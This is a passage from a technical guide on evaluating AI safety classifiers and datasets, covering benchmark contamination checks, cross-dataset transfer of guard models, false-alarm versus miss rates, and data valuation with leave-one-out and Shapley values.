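Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routine Compliance*, trained models on trick questions and then on safety data. They found no exact matches between the 5,076 instructions in their safety data and the jailbreak tests Strata-Sword, WildJailbreak and SafeDialBench. They had left jailbreaks out of the safety data, so any remaining overlap would be in the underlying requests.

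Exact matching can't rule out that kind of overlap, because a plain request wouldn't match a disguised version of itself. In addition, half of the instructions came from a dataset for testing Chinese language models, and any that stayed in Chinese couldn't have matched WildJailbreak's English prompts. The result doesn't cover the 72,000 trick questions, 681 of which concerned safety, or the models' pretraining. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar case, in which PKU-SafeRLHF training data overlapped with jailbreak tests in topic but not in exact prompts.

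In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a method that used prompts from WildJailbreak. On the WildJailbreak test, the share of responses that a judge considered unsafe or controversial fell from 82% to 2.25%, a reduction of 97%. The reductions were 87% on Strata-Sword and 72% on SafeDialBench, neither of which supplied training prompts. The larger reduction on WildJailbreak doesn't prove an unfair advantage, because the tests differ in difficulty and scoring, but taking training and test prompts from the same source could help a model even if no sentence appears in both.

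A more forgiving check breaks texts into n-grams and measures containment:

containment = n-grams of the test item found in the training text / all n-grams of the test item

The test prompt "how do I pick the lock on a shed door" has eight three-word sequences. A training prompt that is identical except for "car" in place of "shed" shares six of them, so containment is 0.75. The training prompt "What's the way to open a shed without its key" shares none, although it is closer to the original request.

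Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, used this kind of check on the 464,092 training examples of their Russian and English guard. They first tested the check itself by planting test items in the training data. Full copies had a containment of 1, and copies with a fifth of the text missing had at least 0.70. They then counted the real overlaps:

| Test set | Items that overlap with the training data |
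|---|---|
| Prompt injection, Russian | 27.1% |
| Aegis 2.0 prompts | 21.3% |
| S-Eval attacks | 10.0% |
| ToxicChat | 3.2% |
| Prompt injection, English | 0.07% |

The low figure for English prompt injection is misleading. The English and Russian prompts are the same items in different languages, and a check that compares words can't detect translated copies.

The Aegis overlap remained even though the developers had tried to filter those items out. An earlier rule based on four-character sequences would have removed 92–96% of the candidate training examples, so they replaced it with a looser one. For most of the data, the looser rule deleted only exact matches of at least 40 characters.

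This overlap seems to have had little effect on the guard's Aegis score. Its F1 was 0.8229 on all 1,964 Aegis prompts and 0.8230 after the developers removed 199 exact matches. Removing every prompt with at least 50% containment lowered F1 only to 0.809. A tester who finds overlap should therefore rescore without the affected items before deciding how much it matters.

Rescoring is less informative when a guard is almost perfect. The same guard caught all but four of the 4,417 Russian prompt injections, so removing items could hardly change its recall. The remaining items still came from a repository that had supplied training data, and Oblakov and colleagues don't treat the result as independent evidence that the guard generalises.

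A tester can find paraphrases by using embeddings to retrieve the training items most similar to each test item, then having a person decide whether they make the same request. This is worth the effort because paraphrases can greatly raise scores. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on reworded test items brought a 13-billion-parameter model up to GPT-4's level, and n-gram filters did not catch the rewordings.

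The human review is necessary because texts about the same subject tend to have similar embeddings. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) warns that this can inflate estimates of contamination for computer-security data. *Jailbreak Antidote* (2024) measured a similarity of 0.840 between the harmful and benign halves of JailbreakBench, which has 100 prompts of each kind, compared with 0.768 between JailbreakBench and a separate safety dataset. Prompts with opposite labels can therefore be similar without being copies. A similarity score for whole datasets can also miss copies, because two copied prompts in a hundred would barely change it.

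A language model can do the review instead of a person, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that this is expensive and the result depends on the model. It recommends that any report of "no contamination detected" also state the method and access used, because no method finds every kind of contamination.

### Shared ancestry among public datasets

A tester can sometimes find a shared source without any search, by reading how the makers of each dataset collected their prompts. Many safety datasets reuse the same few sources:

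| Dataset or guard | Where some of its prompts came from | Test to treat with caution |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, training part | HH-RLHF prompts from the Aegis training set | Aegis |
| WildGuardMix, training part | The same synthetic prompts as its test part | WildGuardMix, test part |
| ExpGuardMix, training part | HH-RLHF and Aegis 2.0 | Aegis 2.0 |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | WildGuardMix and HH-RLHF | WildGuardMix, test part |
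| Nvidia's Nemotron Safety Guard | Aegis 2.0 | Aegis 2.0 |
| JailbreakBench | AdvBench and HarmBench | JailbreakBench, for models trained on either source |

The case in the first row could affect a headline result. Rao and colleagues trained their guard on 3,099 HH-RLHF prompts that also make up the Aegis training set, then scored it on the Aegis test set, which presumably came from the same pool. Over five public tests of harmful prompts, the guard's average F1 was 86.1, compared with 84.6 for GPT-4. Without Aegis, the averages would be 85.3 and 84.7, reducing the guard's lead from 1.5 points to 0.6.

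The guard's Aegis score may still reflect real ability. When the researchers retrained the guard without the prompts that people had written for earlier datasets, its average on the five tests fell to 84.8. The drop could mean that human-written prompts are useful for training, or that the guard had scored higher because some of its training data came from the same source as Aegis.

Two datasets that draw on the same source don't necessarily share items, since their makers may have taken different prompts from it. A tester should still check related datasets, such as BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, for shared prompts before treating them as independent tests. Datasets can also share a taxonomy, generator or judge without sharing any items, a problem that the section on circularity covers.

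### Testing how predictable the items are

Developers rarely publish all their training data. If a tester can see the probability that a model gives to each word, another option is to check whether it finds the test items suspiciously predictable. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to the i-th of N words (strictly, tokens), given the words before it. Perplexity is 2 if the model assigns every word a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it assigns every word 0.1. A model that scores 2 on a published prompt and about 10 on several equally natural rewordings has probably seen the original.

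Comparing prompts with rewordings matters because a model can predict some prompts without having seen them. AdvBench's stock phrases, for example, would be easy to guess.

This check can also miss contamination in guard models. Oblakov and colleagues trained their guard to predict only the verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", not the words of the prompt. A guard trained this way could learn the right verdict for a test prompt without getting better at predicting its wording. A tester would then have to check whether the guard's verdicts are more accurate on the test prompts than on new ones.

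### Public and newly written prompts

A tester can compare a model's scores on public and new prompts using only its outputs, so the method works with almost any model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy was only 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, at 6.5 points. Young suggests that such gaps may come from contamination, but acknowledges that the study can't prove it.

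One problem is that the public and new sets have very different proportions of benign prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are benign, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that allowed everything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a gap of 31 points even with no contamination.

Young's overall figures make it possible to estimate accuracy on harmful prompts alone. For Qwen3Guard-8B:

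1. It was right on 82.0% of the 935 harmful prompts in the whole study, or about 767.
2. It was right on 33.8% of the 145 new prompts, or 49.
3. Since 10 of the new prompts were benign, it correctly blocked between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful ones, or 29–36%.
4. The other 718 to 728 correct blocks were among the 800 harmful public prompts, which gives 90–91%.

(The prompt counts for the separate sources add up to 100 more than the stated total. This calculation uses the stated total, which fits the accuracy figures.) The same steps give these results for five of the guards:

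| Guard | Reported gap | Harmful public prompts blocked | Harmful new prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 points | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The mix of prompts can explain all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's gap, since the model missed most harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard-8B's gap is still at least 53 points on harmful prompts alone, so the mix can't fully explain it.

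Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's small gap is weak evidence that it is a good guard, because a guard that guessed at random would have no gap. Granite-Guardian missed about half the harmful prompts in both sets and classified only 66% of benign prompts correctly.

The remaining gaps could have causes other than contamination. The new prompts mostly place a request in a professional setting, such as academic research or a company's security review, while JailbreakBench's harmful prompts are blunt. Difficulty also varies a lot among public prompts. Across all ten guards, error rates were 9–28% on JailbreakBench's categories but 57% and 55% on two public collections of jailbreaks. If public exposure were enough to make prompts easy, the guards should have done much better on those collections.

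Some of the labels are debatable too. The new prompts include a question about which household chemicals people should never mix, which is ordinary safety advice. Nearly all the borderline prompts were labeled as ones to refuse, so a guard that allowed this question was probably marked wrong. The reported kappa of 0.89 measures agreement between annotators, so it doesn't show whether refusing these prompts is right.

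### Separating contamination from difficulty

A better comparison would report harmful and benign prompts separately. It would also use new prompts that resemble the public ones in topic, length and bluntness, with labels from people who don't know which prompts are new. If Qwen3Guard-8B also blocked 90% of the new prompts, memorisation wouldn't be needed to explain its score on the public ones. If it blocked far fewer, contamination would become a much more likely explanation.

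Rewriting the public prompts in a professional style would be less informative, because a drop in accuracy could mean either that the guard struggles with the style or that it had memorised the original wording.

Even careful matching may leave the new prompts somewhat harder. A tester can estimate that difference with a second guard that has definitely not seen the public items:

contamination effect = (suspect guard's public score − its new score) − (clean guard's public score − its new score)

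Suppose the suspect guard blocks 90% of the public prompts and 60% of the new ones, while the clean guard blocks 80% and 65%. The suspect guard's rate drops by 30 points and the clean guard's by 15, so the estimated effect of contamination is 15 points. This assumes that the extra difficulty of the new prompts would affect both guards equally, so several clean guards would be better than one.

WildGuard would be a good place to start because its fine-tuning data is public. Anyone could search that data for Young's public prompts, remove any matches and recalculate the gap. The prompts could still have been in the pretraining data of WildGuard's base model.

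A developer can also measure the effect of contamination by adding a random half of a test set to a guard's training data and comparing the guard's scores on the two halves. Because the split is random, the halves should be about equally difficult, so any large difference in scores would come from exposure. This would show how much contamination can raise a score, but not whether another developer's guard is contaminated.

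### The GuardNet comparison

In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) report an even larger drop. An existing detector, protectai-v2, had an F1 of 1.000 on 50 prompts that overlapped with public data, but 0.000 on JailbreakBench's 200 prompts, which they describe as unseen. They take this as evidence of memorisation.

But the detector was built to spot prompt injection, while JailbreakBench's harmful prompts are mostly plain requests for harmful content. It could fail to flag those because they are outside its task.

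The score of zero also depends on the threshold, which must have been a fixed one that none of the harmful prompts reached. The researchers describe the score as the best F1 over all thresholds, but that can't be right, because flagging all 200 prompts would give a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The detector's AUROC was 0.60, so it ranked harmful prompts slightly better than chance.

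GuardNet, the researchers' own system, also did worse on JailbreakBench. Its F1 fell from 0.92 on the 50 prompts to 0.71, only slightly above the score it would get by flagging everything. The 0.92 came from choosing a favourable threshold, and the default threshold gave 0.77. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, fell from 0.947 to 0.747.

That is good evidence that the 50-prompt test overstates how well GuardNet would do on harmful requests in general, but weak evidence of contamination, because the prompts changed in type as well as familiarity. A language model wrote the 50 prompts, and Neves and colleagues acknowledge that it may have reproduced known attacks. With so few prompts, a few familiar ones could change the score noticeably.

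### Private and regenerated tests

Many testers try to prevent contamination by keeping their prompts private, but then nobody else can check the labels or repeat the test. Young reasonably withheld the detailed templates for the new attack prompts to prevent misuse, but this makes the disputed labels harder to examine.

Private tests can also favour the people who wrote them. Oblakov and colleagues ranked 35 guards on 19 groups of tests, three of which they had written and used during development. Their guard came third overall but fifth on the 16 public groups. The difference may reflect the guard's focus on Russian, but outsiders can't check because the private tests haven't been released.

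The same developers also set aside a test of 156 requests and 156 responses and ran it only once, after finishing the guard, so they couldn't adjust the guard to suit the test. But they didn't include the test in their final search for overlap, so some of its items may have been in the training data.

Another approach is to generate new versions of a test automatically. *SDEval* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that accept both text and images. It alters the prompts and pictures in existing safety benchmarks and uses a language model to check that the meaning stays the same. On one safety score, where higher is better, InternVL-3-78B fell from 39.0 to 21.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 56.4 to 51.9.

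The researchers say the new versions reduce data leakage. They also deliberately made the tests more complex, so the lower scores could come from either change. To measure memorisation, a developer would need versions no harder than the originals. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the alterations before scoring, then reporting results on both the original and the altered items with confidence intervals.

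Regenerated tests are also harder to reproduce. If two laboratories generate their own versions, a difference between their models' scores may come from the prompts. Publishing the generator and its random settings would let others recreate the same test, but developers could then train on its output. A reasonable compromise is to give every model the same private version for a fixed period, then publish that version when a new one replaces it so that others can check the old results.

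Angulo and colleagues also propose a disclosure form that would accompany each published score and record the precautions taken against each of their five types of contamination. None of the 41 documents they audited, which included model developers' releases and evaluation papers, addressed all five. The form needs work, since two outside coders who applied the audit's categories had a median kappa of only 0.21, mostly because they disagreed about when a category applied. But it allows "unknown" as an answer, which would be accurate for most guards built on a model with undisclosed pretraining data.

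## Transfer: how well classifiers trained on the dataset work elsewhere

A classifier has an advantage on a test set from the dataset it was trained on, even when no test items have leaked into the training data, because the same team usually collected both sets and labelled them under one policy. A deployed guard gets prompts from many other sources. Developers therefore also measure transfer, or how well a classifier trained on one dataset performs on others.

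### The cross-dataset protocol

The standard experiment trains one classifier on each dataset and tests it on all of them. The scores reflect the data only if everything else stays the same:

1. Choose one base model and one training recipe.
2. Convert all labels to a common scheme, usually "harmful" and "harmless".
3. Delete items that appear in more than one dataset.
4. Draw the same number of training examples from each dataset, with the same share of harmful ones.
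5. Train a classifier on each sample, and set its threshold using held-out items from the same dataset.
6. Test every classifier on the test part of every dataset, again with the same share of harmful items.
7. Repeat with several random seeds, which change the sample and the order of the examples, and report how much the scores vary.

Suppose a developer does this for three datasets and gets these F1 scores:

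| Trained on | Test A | Test B | Test C | Average on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.735 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.60 |

B is the best choice for a guard that will receive unfamiliar prompts because it has the highest average on the other tests, (0.75 + 0.72) / 2 = 0.735, despite having the lowest score on its own. C has the highest score on its own test but the lowest average elsewhere.

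The averages aren't perfectly comparable because each one leaves out the dataset's own test, which raises the average if that test is unusually hard. A fairer comparison of two datasets uses only tests that come from neither. For B and C, that leaves test A, where the classifier trained on B scores 0.75 and the one trained on C scores 0.55.

Comparing datasets at equal sample sizes shows how useful their data are per example. The experiment is worth repeating at full size, because a developer with 90,000 examples will want to use them all.

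### Lessons from hate-speech research

Hate speech researchers found poor transfer before guard models were common. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) reviews seven studies that tested classifiers on datasets they weren't trained on. In one study, classifiers built on BERT, a small language model, lost between 2 and 30 points of F1 on a new dataset. In another, two older kinds of neural network lost more than 30 points.

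Some of the original scores were too high. One study in the review found that the developers of a leading classifier had duplicated examples of the rarer class before splitting the data, so copies of the same post could end up in both the training and test sets.

The studies disagree about what makes a dataset transfer well. One study attributed good transfer to a large share of abusive posts. Another attributed it to explicit abuse and less biased sampling, and the two datasets that transferred best in that study had the fewest abusive posts. The datasets are few and differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

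In 2021, Fortuna and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, described in *Towards Weakly-Supervised Hate Speech Classification Across Datasets* (Jin, Wanner and colleagues, 2023). They trained 1,698 classifiers with different algorithms, datasets and settings. Transfer depended on the model as well as the data, and models that had already learned from large amounts of text had the most potential to transfer well. They also tried to predict transfer from features of each dataset. They found that a classifier had to do well on test data from its own dataset before it could do well elsewhere, and that inconsistent class definitions hurt transfer.

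A good score on a dataset's own test isn't enough, though. Jaf and Barakat (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Public Hatespeech Datasets*, came close to the protocol above. They reduced the labels of ten datasets to "hate" and "not hate", balanced the two classes, and trained the same BERT classifier on each dataset, although they let the sizes vary. The table shows six of the ten, named after their first authors:

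| Dataset | Items after balancing | F1 on its own test | Average F1 on the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 2,860 | 0.930 | 0.583 |
| Suryawanshi | 606 | 0.902 | 0.531 |
| Kennedy | 92,042 | 0.841 | 0.581 |
| Qian | 4,696 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Vidgen B | 8,186 | 0.740 | 0.649 |
| Gomez | 50,526 | 0.697 | 0.363 |

Across all ten datasets, the rank correlation between a classifier's score on its own dataset's test and its score elsewhere is about −0.2, so a developer would learn almost nothing about transfer from a dataset's own test. Davidson, for example, came first on its own test but sixth elsewhere, and Qian's ranks were the reverse. Size didn't help much either. Kennedy has nearly 20 times as many items as Qian but transferred worse.

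Qian still leads Davidson on the eight tests that come from neither dataset, averaging 0.635 to Davidson's 0.566. But Davidson did much better on Kennedy's test, scoring 0.729 to Qian's 0.595, so a developer who knows what kind of text a guard will screen should look at the most similar test as well as the average. Qian's lead over Vidgen B is only 0.007 and might disappear with another random seed.

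### Transfer between safety datasets

Safety datasets show similar losses. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, ran a leave-one-out version of the experiment, in which they trained a detector on ten datasets and tested it on an eleventh. The detector uses a language model's internal activations. It averages the activations for acceptable texts and for violating ones, then scores a new text by its position along the line between the two averages. Seven of the eleven datasets concern safety, and the rest concern regulation and professional advice. These are the AUROCs for the safety datasets:

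| Test dataset | Trained on the other ten | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.706 | 0.846 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.708 | 0.898 |
| Aegis | 0.639 | 0.833 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.694 | 0.780 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.718 | 0.864 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.740 | 0.800 |
| BeaverTails | 0.820 | 0.810 |

The average over these seven datasets falls from 0.83 to 0.72. Over all eleven, it falls from 0.849 to 0.728. A much simpler classifier based on word frequencies also averaged 0.728 on the held-out datasets, so much of what transfers may be vocabulary.

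Holding out BeaverTails did not lower AUROC on it, possibly because the related dataset PKU-SafeRLHF was still in the training pool. When the researchers held out a whole family of datasets, either all the safety ones or all the regulatory ones, AUROC fell to about chance. A leave-one-out score therefore depends heavily on which datasets related to the test set remain in the pool. It also measures the pool as a whole, so it can't show how useful any single dataset is for training.

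What a dataset records about each example may matter as much for transfer as how many sources it draws on. In *GuardReasoner* (2025), a guard model fine-tuned only on WildGuardMix did about as well as one fine-tuned on a mixture of several datasets. Training on examples with written reasoning helped more, and gave a 1-billion-parameter model an F1 score 6.3 points higher than the mixture did. In *ThinkGuard* (2025), a guard model trained on labels alone scored poorly on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, while one also trained on written critiques had steadier scores across four datasets.

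Training data from the same source as a test can raise the score on that test much more than scores on other tests. *UniGuard* (2026) describes adding examples to a guard's training data, based on the training split of PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark that involves written safety policies. The guard's score on the test split rose from 64.78 to 70.26, but it improved only slightly on two other benchmarks. A developer who looked only at PolicyGuardBench would greatly overestimate how much the new data had helped.

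A small drop on outside data can also overstate how well a classifier transfers. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes guards for AI agents that had an F1 of at least 94% on tests their developers had built. The largest guard had an F1 of 91.29% on prompts adapted from five public benchmarks. But 67% of the adapted prompts are harmful, compared with 46% in the developers' own prompt test, which makes a high F1 easier to get on the adapted prompts. A guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 81% on them and 63% on the developers' own prompt test. The developers also kept only prompts that fitted their taxonomy. The section on circularity discusses this problem.

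### Separating the data from the training recipe

When two teams train guards on different data with different methods, either could explain a gap in their scores. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVision*, varied the two separately for guards that classify images. They started from a general-purpose model, InternVL2_5-2B, and an existing image guard, LLaVAGuard-13B. They trained each on their own new dataset, VisionHarm-T, with and without their new training recipe, and also used the recipe with the older LLaVAGuard dataset:

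| Training | InternVL2_5-2B | LLaVAGuard-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 36.9% | 68.9% |
| New dataset, without the new recipe | 63.1% | 85.7% |
| Older dataset, with the new recipe | 73.4% | 74.4% |
| New dataset, with the new recipe | 91.8% | 93.0% |

InternVL's accuracy is 29 points lower without the recipe and 18 points lower with the older dataset, while LLaVAGuard's is 7 points lower without the recipe and 19 points lower with the older dataset. Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the recipe contributes more than the dataset therefore holds only for InternVL. LLaVAGuard could already act as a guard, so it may have had less to gain from a better recipe, while the new images helped both models.

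Even this experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the dataset from that of the recipe. The new dataset has about 525,000 training images and the older one about 5,000, so the comparison also reflects their difference in size. The recipe removes doubtful images from the training data, so it also changes the dataset. Xu and colleagues don't name the test set, and if it came from VisionHarm-T, the comparison favored the new dataset. Training on 5,000 images from each dataset and testing on a third one would compare them more fairly.

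The base model also affects the results. After training on the new dataset without the new recipe, InternVL and LLaVAGuard were still nearly 23 points apart. A developer who tried one dataset on InternVL and another on LLaVAGuard could easily mistake a difference between the models for a difference between the datasets.

Researchers can compare training methods by training each on the same data. In *GSPR*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) retrained a rival guard model on the data they had used to train their own. Their tests included four datasets whose taxonomies their model had seen in training and four with other taxonomies, so readers can check whether a method's advantage holds when the policy changes.

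### An early comparison of preference datasets

For a preference dataset, transfer means that a reward model trained on it can pick the better response in unfamiliar comparisons. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) tested this for HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and two broader datasets, UltraFeedback and LMSYS Arena Preferences. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, then tested each one on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on RewardBench, a benchmark with separate parts for skills such as chat, reasoning and safety.

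A standard formula turns the difference between two responses' scores into a probability:

P(response 1 is better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score 1 − score 2)))

A response that scores 2 points higher than the other gets a probability of 0.88, and equal scores give 0.5. A comparison counts as correct if the model gives the better response a probability above 0.5.

The researchers first varied the amount of data. Training on more examples improved accuracy on a dataset's own test, but often made no difference to the RewardBench score and sometimes lowered it. On the safety part of RewardBench, 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF, though much of HH-RLHF concerns ordinary helpfulness rather than safety. HH-RLHF did best on the reasoning part, which suggests that relevance to the task matters more than size.

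Next they tested the effect of wrong labels by swapping the better and worse responses in a random share of pairs. They report that accuracy held until they had swapped 30–40% of the labels, but their table shows that with 30% swapped, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy. The lowest figure is for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF. Since guessing gives 50%, a model that kept 78.9% of a best accuracy of 70% would drop to about 55% and lose three-quarters of its advantage over chance.

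Random errors do limited harm because they can shrink a majority without reversing it. Suppose 90% of raters prefer response 1, and then 30% of the labels flip at random. The share of labels favouring response 1 falls to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. A model trained on those labels would be less confident, but would still choose response 1. Shen and colleagues found that predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 as they added noise.

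By this reasoning, the average error rate of about 6% that Zhu and colleagues found in 11 datasets would do little damage to a reward model if the errors were random. Systematic errors are more dangerous. If raters consistently prefer confident medical advice even when it is harmful, the labels for those questions will be wrong, and more data won't correct them. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores of good and bad responses are, and a chatbot in training gets a weaker signal when those scores are nearly equal.

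The third measure was the similarity between the two responses in each pair. HH-RLHF has many more near-identical pairs than UltraFeedback. The researchers selected pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.8 and compared them with a random sample of the same size. Training on the selected pairs often helped the 350-million-parameter model but made little difference to the larger ones, so similarity alone is a poor reason to discard pairs when training a large reward model.

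These reward models are all small by current standards, and the benefit of extra or cleaner data could differ for larger ones. Shen and colleagues recommend that makers of new datasets report, for several models, how much better training on the full dataset works than training on 10–25% of it. This test would take little compute to repeat as base models change.

### What a low transfer score can mean

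A low score can come from poor training data, but also from a difference in policy or from wrong labels in the test. The rest of the matrix often helps to tell these apart:

| Cause | Typical pattern | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Poor training data | The dataset's classifier does badly on nearly every test | Re-label a sample of the training data |
| A different policy | The classifier does well on some tests and badly on others | Sort its errors by harm category and compare the definitions |
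| Faulty test labels | Every classifier does badly on the test, including the one trained on the same dataset | Re-label a random sample of the test |

In Jaf and Barakat's study, the classifier trained on the Gomez dataset transferred worst, and the other classifiers did worst on the Gomez test. The Gomez classifier also scored lower on its own test than any other classifier did on its own. Its F1, averaged over both classes, was 0.253 on Qian's test and 0.292 on Davidson's. On a balanced test, giving every post the same label would score about 0.33, so this classifier was wrong more often than it was right.

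Reversed labels would produce a score clearly below chance, and two tables in the study are inconsistent about whether the larger class, with 112,787 posts, is the hateful one. The original posts also combined text with images, so the text alone may not show why a post is hateful. That could explain a score near chance, but not one clearly below it. Anyone planning to use the dataset should check the label conversion before attributing the score to the data.

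Differences in policy can affect scores just as much. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards against written rules from eight areas, including finance, education and social media. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 83.5 on cybersecurity but 5.3 on rules from the EU AI Act. Even categories with the same name can differ between areas. For example, a privacy violation in a personnel department is unlike one on social media. Llama Guard 4's low score on the EU rules is weak evidence that its training data was bad, because its developers may never have meant it to enforce those rules.

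If the test has a category with no counterpart in the training data, the low score reflects a gap in coverage, and relabelling won't help. Jin and colleagues point out that a developer would need to collect new labelled examples before ordinary training could work.

In other cases the policies differ mainly in strictness, and a new threshold is enough. Sadhu and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard on descriptions of possible regulatory violations. It ranked them well, with an AUROC of 0.908, but its F1 at the default threshold was only 0.158. Choosing a threshold from ten labelled pairs raised F1 to 0.804. A transfer matrix should therefore include AUROC as well as F1. When AUROC is high but F1 is low, the classifier separates the classes well, and a few labelled examples from the new source may be enough to choose a better threshold.

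Those examples must come from the new source. In the leave-one-out experiment, using one fixed threshold for every dataset raised the false positive rate to as high as 77–94%.

### False alarms and misses

Because F1 can hide which kind of mistake a classifier makes, as it did on ToxicChat in the first section, each cell of the matrix also needs separate rates for false alarms and misses. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, measured both for finished models on seven benchmarks, including BeaverTails, XSTest, WildGuardMix and Aegis. Hu took about 200 items from each, roughly half of them harmful, and asked general-purpose language models whether to flag them:

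| Model | Accuracy | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5% | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% |

Llama flagged 85% of the benign content, while OLMo missed 54% of the harmful content. Gemma and Qwen differ by only 3 points in accuracy, but most of Gemma's errors are false alarms and most of Qwen's are misses.

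Which model is better depends on how common harmful content is and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Hu combines these in a formula:

cost = (1 − harmful share) × false alarm rate + harmful share × cost of a miss × miss rate

Which classifier is better depends on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If 5% of content is harmful and the two errors are equally bad, OLMo's weighted error is 0.12 and Gemma's is 0.26. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, OLMo's weighted error rises to 0.36 and Gemma's only to 0.30. An operator could choose between them using their miss and false-alarm rates, but not using accuracy.

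Hu also tested four dedicated guard models on six of the benchmarks. All had fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models did on average, but Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses are items its policy doesn't cover.

Converting seven labelling schemes into one could have introduced errors. To check, Hu had two language models re-label 150 items from six of the benchmarks without seeing the converted labels. The models' kappas with the converted labels were 0.89 and 0.87 overall, but only 0.68 and 0.61 on the 25 items from Aegis. The two models agreed closely with each other on those 25 items (kappa 0.91), which suggests a problem with the Aegis labels or a mismatch in policy. However, both models could have made the same mistakes, and 25 items is a very small sample. Anyone building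 a transfer matrix should check the label conversion separately for each dataset, because a good overall kappa can hide a low kappa on one of them.

The error rates also depend on the prompt. Hu's models answered "A" to flag an item and "B" to leave it alone. When Hu swapped the letters on three of the benchmarks, Llama's average false alarm rate fell from 88% to 37%. On one of the three, a set of moral judgments, the share of harmful items OLMo missed fell from 80% to 2%, while its false alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%. For models that answer through a prompt, testing both letter assignments would show how much of an apparent difference comes from the wording.

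## Data valuation: what each example contributes

A transfer score applies to a whole dataset, but a developer may want to know which examples helped and which hurt. Data valuation gives each example, or each source of examples, a share of the credit for a trained model's score on a chosen target set. Developers use these values to find bad examples and to select small training sets from large ones.

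### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

The simplest method is to train the model with and without an example and compare the scores:

leave-one-out value = U(all data) − U(all data except the example)

Here U is the target-set score of a model trained on the data in brackets. A dataset of 15,000 examples would need 15,001 training runs, and more in practice because scores vary with the random seed. If their standard deviation is one point and an example is worth 0.01 points, it would take about 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it for the difference in mean scores to be twice its standard error. Leave-one-out is therefore more practical for whole sources than for single examples.

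It also has a problem with duplicates. Suppose a developer has three sources of training data, and B is a copy of A:

| Training data | Points added to the score |
|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 10 |
| C alone | 6 |
| A and B | 10 |
| C with A, B or both | 16 |

Removing A from the full set doesn't change the score, because B is still there, so A's leave-one-out value is 16 − 16 = 0. B's value is also 0, and C's is 16 − 10 = 6. Each value is correct for a single removal, but a developer who deleted both A and B because their values are 0 would lose 10 points.

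The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with this by considering every combination of the other sources:

Shapley value of i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [U(S and i) − U(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of sources that leaves out i, and n is the number of sources. The formula gives the same result as adding the sources one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each one adds when it arrives:

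| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The values add up to 16, the score of the full set, and the two copies share the credit equally. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions: the values add up to the total, interchangeable sources get equal values, a source that never adds anything gets zero, and values for several tests can be added together.

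Those conditions make sense for dividing a payment among the people who supplied the data, but they are less suited to choosing data. C has the highest Shapley value, but a developer with room for only one source should take A or B, each of which is worth 10 points by itself. Deleting A would lose no points, despite its value of 5.

### Influence functions

Both methods need a lot of retraining. An influence function instead estimates, from a single trained model, how the loss on the target set would change if one training example counted slightly more. (The loss is the error that training tries to reduce.) Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, give the formula as:

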